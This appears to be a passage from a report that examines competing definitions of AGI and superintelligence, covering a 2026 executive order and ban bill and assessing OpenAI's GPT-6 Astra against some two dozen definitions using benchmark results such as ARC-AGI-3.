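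Convenience is still a good reason to use "AGI" in conversation or as the name of a research field, but not in a contract, a law or a forecast, where someone eventually has to decide whether AGI has been achieved.

### What happened to "superintelligence"

Toner's suggested replacement acquired a much broader official meaning within months. One reader of her essay had already warned that misleading definitions of superintelligence were starting to appear. Then, on 29 September 2026, an executive order directed US federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as the name for all AI. The order changed the term without changing the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November, so the official term now also covers simple systems such as spam filters.

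The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which uses the word in almost the opposite way. The bill, which has not become law, would ban superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. If it passed while the order was in force, officials would use the same name for software on their own computers and for systems they were supposed to ban. In November, the government technology site Nextgov ran a headline announcing that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*), although the order already applied that name to software that Nextgov's readers in federal agencies had.

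The bill includes precursor traits because a ban that applied only once superintelligence existed might come too late. But weaker systems may have the same traits, and the magazine Reason argued that the bill would criminalise AI that people use today.

LawAI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* calls this kind of mismatch "governance misspecification", in which a law regulates a stand-in that doesn't match what lawmakers care about. For example, in the 1990s the US restricted exports of "high-performance computers" above a fixed speed. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the government had to change the threshold six times in a decade, and the controls still became less effective. LawAI also notes that courts in many countries interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning. If agencies call all AI "Super Intelligence" for long enough, that could affect how a judge reads the term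 in a statute that doesn't define it.

Inventing more terms is unlikely to help by itself. LawAI's review found 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, many of which people use interchangeably. A specific description is harder to apply loosely than a name, and Casar moved toward one in November by prioritizing a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. Lawmakers would still have to decide how much of the work the AI must do, and Chojecki and the AI Futures Project disagree widely about that. A numerical threshold like Anthropic's leaves less room for argument about wording, but METR's wide range of estimates suggests that people would then argue about the measurement.

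## GPT-6 Astra judged by each definition

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate a computer much as a person does. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026).

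*OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Brockman as saying "I think we're there". He was more cautious in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. There he said that "in some ways" the AGI era had begun, and that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross most people's threshold.

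A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a news report that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

Only days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said on a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and that he had been going to call it an "irrelevant marketing term" (Hermes, 2026, *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*).

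Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived, four years after ChatGPT. He also stressed how much Nvidia computing power had gone into the model, as 吴 (2026) points out in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*. Huang had a commercial reason to say that AGI had arrived, and he had said it before (TechRadar, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’*).

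Neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test. Reporters supplied different definitions for Brockman. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, used the charter's "most economically valuable work", while Constantin used OpenAI's other phrase, "generally smarter than humans". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's statement as a claim about history, like saying the first smartphone began the smartphone era. That reading seems the most accurate, but it makes the statement a prediction about how people will later see 2026, which nobody can check yet.

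### Two scores on one test

The most striking evidence for Brockman's view was a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games that come without instructions. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, announced that the model had saturated the test. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
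|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A game takes many requests to the model. In the standard setup, Astra loses its reasoning after each request and can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the other setup, the software preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses the history when it gets long. The choice of setup affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the second setup, well above its best score in the first. The second setup also cost less at every effort level.

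Many news outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects the outlet's earlier coverage, explains that Sol's score came from the standard setup, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the same two features' effect on Sol. Tripling 7.8% would give only about 23%, so the features can't explain most of Astra's lead. Progress was very fast by either measure, since ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% earlier in the year.

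The standard setup is better for comparing models, because every model gets the same interface. The second setup seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the people who set the human baseline remembered their reasoning between moves. Programmers also added nothing about the games to Astra's hidden reasoning, and any developer can switch on the setup's features. In this setup, at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

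Other software does more than preserve a model's reasoning. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%, according to the toolkit's makers. So a nearly perfect score with help doesn't distinguish Astra from Claude Opus 5, which scored half as much as Astra without help. In another setup, Astra could run code, and it wrote a maze solver and a program to predict the movements of patrols. ARC Prize credits those results to the model and its tools together, because the people it tested had no such tools.

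Surrounding software can also make a model perform worse. Brockman told Stratechery that some of the instructions OpenAI had carefully written to guide earlier models lowered Astra's performance. A model's ability therefore depends on the software around it, so a definition of AGI has to state what software the system may use, as well as which people to compare it with.

ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The foundation had already warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, where Astra still missed more than a third of the available score.

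OpenAI could also choose which score to publish. Its draft announcement gave 98.6%, which matches the run at maximum effort, while the final post gave 99.9%, the best of six runs. The difference is trivial, but The Next Web reports that Fortune found five other figures that changed after publication. One was Astra's rate of made-up answers on an internal test, which changed from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%.

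### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, assessed Astra against the tests researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. Its premise was that no test is generally accepted. Its list includes the coffee and employment tests, psychological tests, and the Lovelace test, in which a system must create something its designers can't explain from its design.

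The comparison shows how little of this anyone had tried with Astra. For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, the AGI Society fell back on evidence from earlier GPT models. Most of Astra's own results came from benchmarks that OpenAI chose to report:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% |
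| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Office processes | 41.4% |

吴 concludes that Astra can match or beat people where the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, but still often fails when the work is long and the goal is vague. The scores fit that pattern but don't prove it, because benchmarks differ in difficulty. A score of 41.4% would be far below human performance if office workers typically scored 95% on the same test, but close to it if they scored 40%.

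The AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. The two models could be counted together as AGI only under a definition that refers to "systems", like the one in OpenAI's charter.

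### The Marcus–Brundage test

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, replied to Huang by pointing to a test of his own. He and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, had devised it for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. It has ten tasks:

1. Watch a new film, follow the plot and the jokes, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
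2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries without making anything up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
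8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, with little or no human help.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help.
10. Turn any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage regard success at eight or more of their tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The public results for Astra give good but partial evidence on two. ARC-AGI-3 is close to the fourth task, though its games are much simpler than most commercial ones. The Navier–Stokes proof is an impressive example of the tenth, but the task requires a system that can do this for any proof.

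The evidence on whether Astra makes things up is mixed. The Next Web reports that its hallucination rate was 51% on one outside test of knowledge, down from 92% for its predecessor, but 4.2% on OpenAI's own test. Neither test involved writing a biography or a legal brief. Fried reports that Astra helped improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers, which is well short of the discoveries the ninth task requires. Nobody has shown that Astra can do eight of the ten tasks.

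Three of the test's tasks require prize-winning work, and a system must pass at least one of them to reach the required eight passes. Almost every human would fail, so failing would be weak evidence that a system is less general than a person.

### The verdicts

The table below applies the main definitions and thresholds from the earlier sections to Astra. "Not tested" means either that nobody has published the necessary results or that the wording makes a test impossible.

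| Definition or threshold | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: can attempt new tasks from instructions | Met | The chatbots of 2023 already could |
| Google DeepMind's Emerging AGI: about as good as an unskilled person at most mental tasks | Met | The chatbots of 2023 already had this rating |
| Chen and colleagues: can do almost all human cognitive tasks | Met | Earlier models passed both tiers of evidence that they require |
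| Aguirre: autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Met | o3 already had the last two, and Astra can also do week-long software tasks alone |
| Gubrud: usable in almost any phase of industry or war | Not met | Even the later GPT-6.2 Astra couldn't load a washing machine with a simulated robot |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Not met | Passed about 21% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index |
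| Survey of AI researchers: does every task better and more cheaply than workers | Not met | Failed about 79% of the same projects |
| Forecasting Research Institute: beats top professionals at 90% of tasks in every desk occupation | Not met | The same failures included design and data analysis |
| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as a human | Not met | Scored 62.7% in the setup that the foundation expects an AGI to master |
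| Minai: acts on its own behalf | Not met | OpenAI trained it to keep to what the user intended |
| AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher | Not met | In November, its forecasters still expected the first one in 2027 |
| Cotra's self-sufficient AI | Not met | People still run the chip factories and power stations |
| OpenAI's "generally smarter than humans" | Not tested | Names no tasks and no group of people |
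| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Not tested | Nobody can compute the score, and it has no threshold |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches a well-educated adult in ten domains | Not tested | No full score appears to exist for Astra |
| Google DeepMind's ten faculties | Not tested | Many of the tests don't exist yet |
| Google DeepMind's Competent AGI: matches the median skilled adult at most mental tasks | Not tested | Nobody has agreed on the list of tasks |
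| Ngo's one-week AGI | Not tested | The week-long tasks that METR used were mostly software |
| Goertzel and Pennachin: controls itself and has feelings | Not tested | No accepted test for feelings exists |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Not tested | A robot using an Astra model tidied a strange kitchen but didn't make coffee |
| Metaculus's stronger question | Not tested | Requires one system to pass four tests, including assembling a model car |
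| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Not tested | Good but partial evidence on two of the ten |

Some of these verdicts can be disputed. The verdict on OpenAI's charter is based on counting whole projects, and a result on GDPval, which is closer to counting tasks, might have supported the opposite verdict. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reported that OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch materials.

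The company Artificial Analysis ran a test weighted towards economically valuable tasks, and The Next Web reports that Astra scored roughly 80 Elo points below its predecessor. In the Elo rating system, which comes from chess, a gap of that size means the older model would win about 61% of comparisons. So Astra was not a clear advance on the kind of work OpenAI's definition covers, though it was much better at some longer projects.

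If one accepted the setup that preserves the model's reasoning, the verdict on ARC Prize's definition would change to "not tested", because a few dozen abstract games can't show that a system could learn every human skill. GPT-6 Astra might not meet Chen and colleagues' definition if one took "almost all" literally and ignored their rules of evidence.

Astra would probably fail Hendrycks and colleagues' definition if someone tested it. Their memory tests rule out external tools, and Brockman told Stratechery that models had gone remarkably far by writing their memories in a scratchpad. He considers it a detail, though, whether a system stores memories in notes or in its weights, as long as it learns and adapts, and an employer would probably agree with him.

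The four definitions that Astra meets give little support to the idea that AGI arrived with this model, which would require Astra to meet a definition that GPT-5.6 Sol did not. Much older models had already met the first three. Aguirre's is the only candidate, and Sol may have met that too, since Franzen reports that Sol scored 65.7% on the computer-use test, compared with 72.6% for Astra. The largest improvement was on ARC-AGI-3, whose makers say the result isn't proof of AGI.

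### Which definitions could settle the question

People could argue about the table indefinitely, because they can pick the row that suits them. Aguilera Briones proposes a way to judge the definitions themselves by asking whether each could settle a public dispute. Each definition gets a rating of high, partial or low on five criteria:

- **Testability.** Could competent people who disagree about AGI agree on whether a system had passed?
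- **Generality.** Does the definition fix a broad range of tasks in advance, or require success at unfamiliar ones? It gets a low rating if someone can choose the tasks after seeing what the system does well.
- **Autonomy.** Does it state whether the system must act on its own? Either answer is fine, but silence is not.
- **Comparison.** Does it specify which people, or what other standard, the system must match?
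- **Stability.** Will a result still mean the same thing after someone revises the test?

A sixth, unrated criterion records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who decides whether a system has passed, whether outsiders can check or appeal that decision, and who may change the rules. Aguilera Briones doesn't add up the ratings, because a total would hide where a definition is weak.

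| Definition | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Better than people at most cognitive tasks" | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
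| Chollet's definition, with the ARC-AGI tests | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| The view that no shared definition is possible | Low | – | – | – | – |

The first row combines common statements. The charter gets only a partial rating for autonomy because it requires "highly autonomous" systems but includes no way to check this. Chollet's definition is rated lower for stability because the second version of the puzzles was harder than the first, so scores on the two aren't comparable.

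Aguilera Briones then applies the definitions to a typical claim from 2023 to 2025, that AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim could hold only under the first definition, and only if the person making it chose a favourable set of tasks. The standard of a well-educated adult comes from a definition that requires success in all ten domains, but the person making the claim applies it only to tasks where AI does well. Brockman's statement is harder to assess because he didn't name a standard.

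These ratings are one person's judgement, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that nobody has checked whether others would give the same ones. At least two look generous. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition gets a high rating for testability, though they accept that graders may reach different totals. Chollet's definition also gets a high rating for testability, but Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that people can agree on every number and still disagree about whether a system has passed. None of the five criteria covers what software counts as part of the system, and it would be sensible to add one that does.

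A vague definition can still settle some cases. The charter doesn't specify how to count work, but a system that passed only 2% of projects and 2% of tasks would fail by any count. The vagueness matters when a system does well by one count and badly by another, as Astra may.

The sixth criterion is the most informative one for the charter. OpenAI wrote the definition, sells the model, and no longer needs an outside panel to agree before declaring AGI. That is a good reason to prefer someone else's verdict, though Brockman may still be right. ARC Prize also wrote its own definition and controls its own test, but it doesn't sell the models, and it published the worse score next to the better one.

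The two best-rated definitions don't support Brockman either. Astra fell short of ARC Prize's standard in the setup the foundation considers decisive, and nobody seems to have run Hendrycks and colleagues' full set of tests on it.
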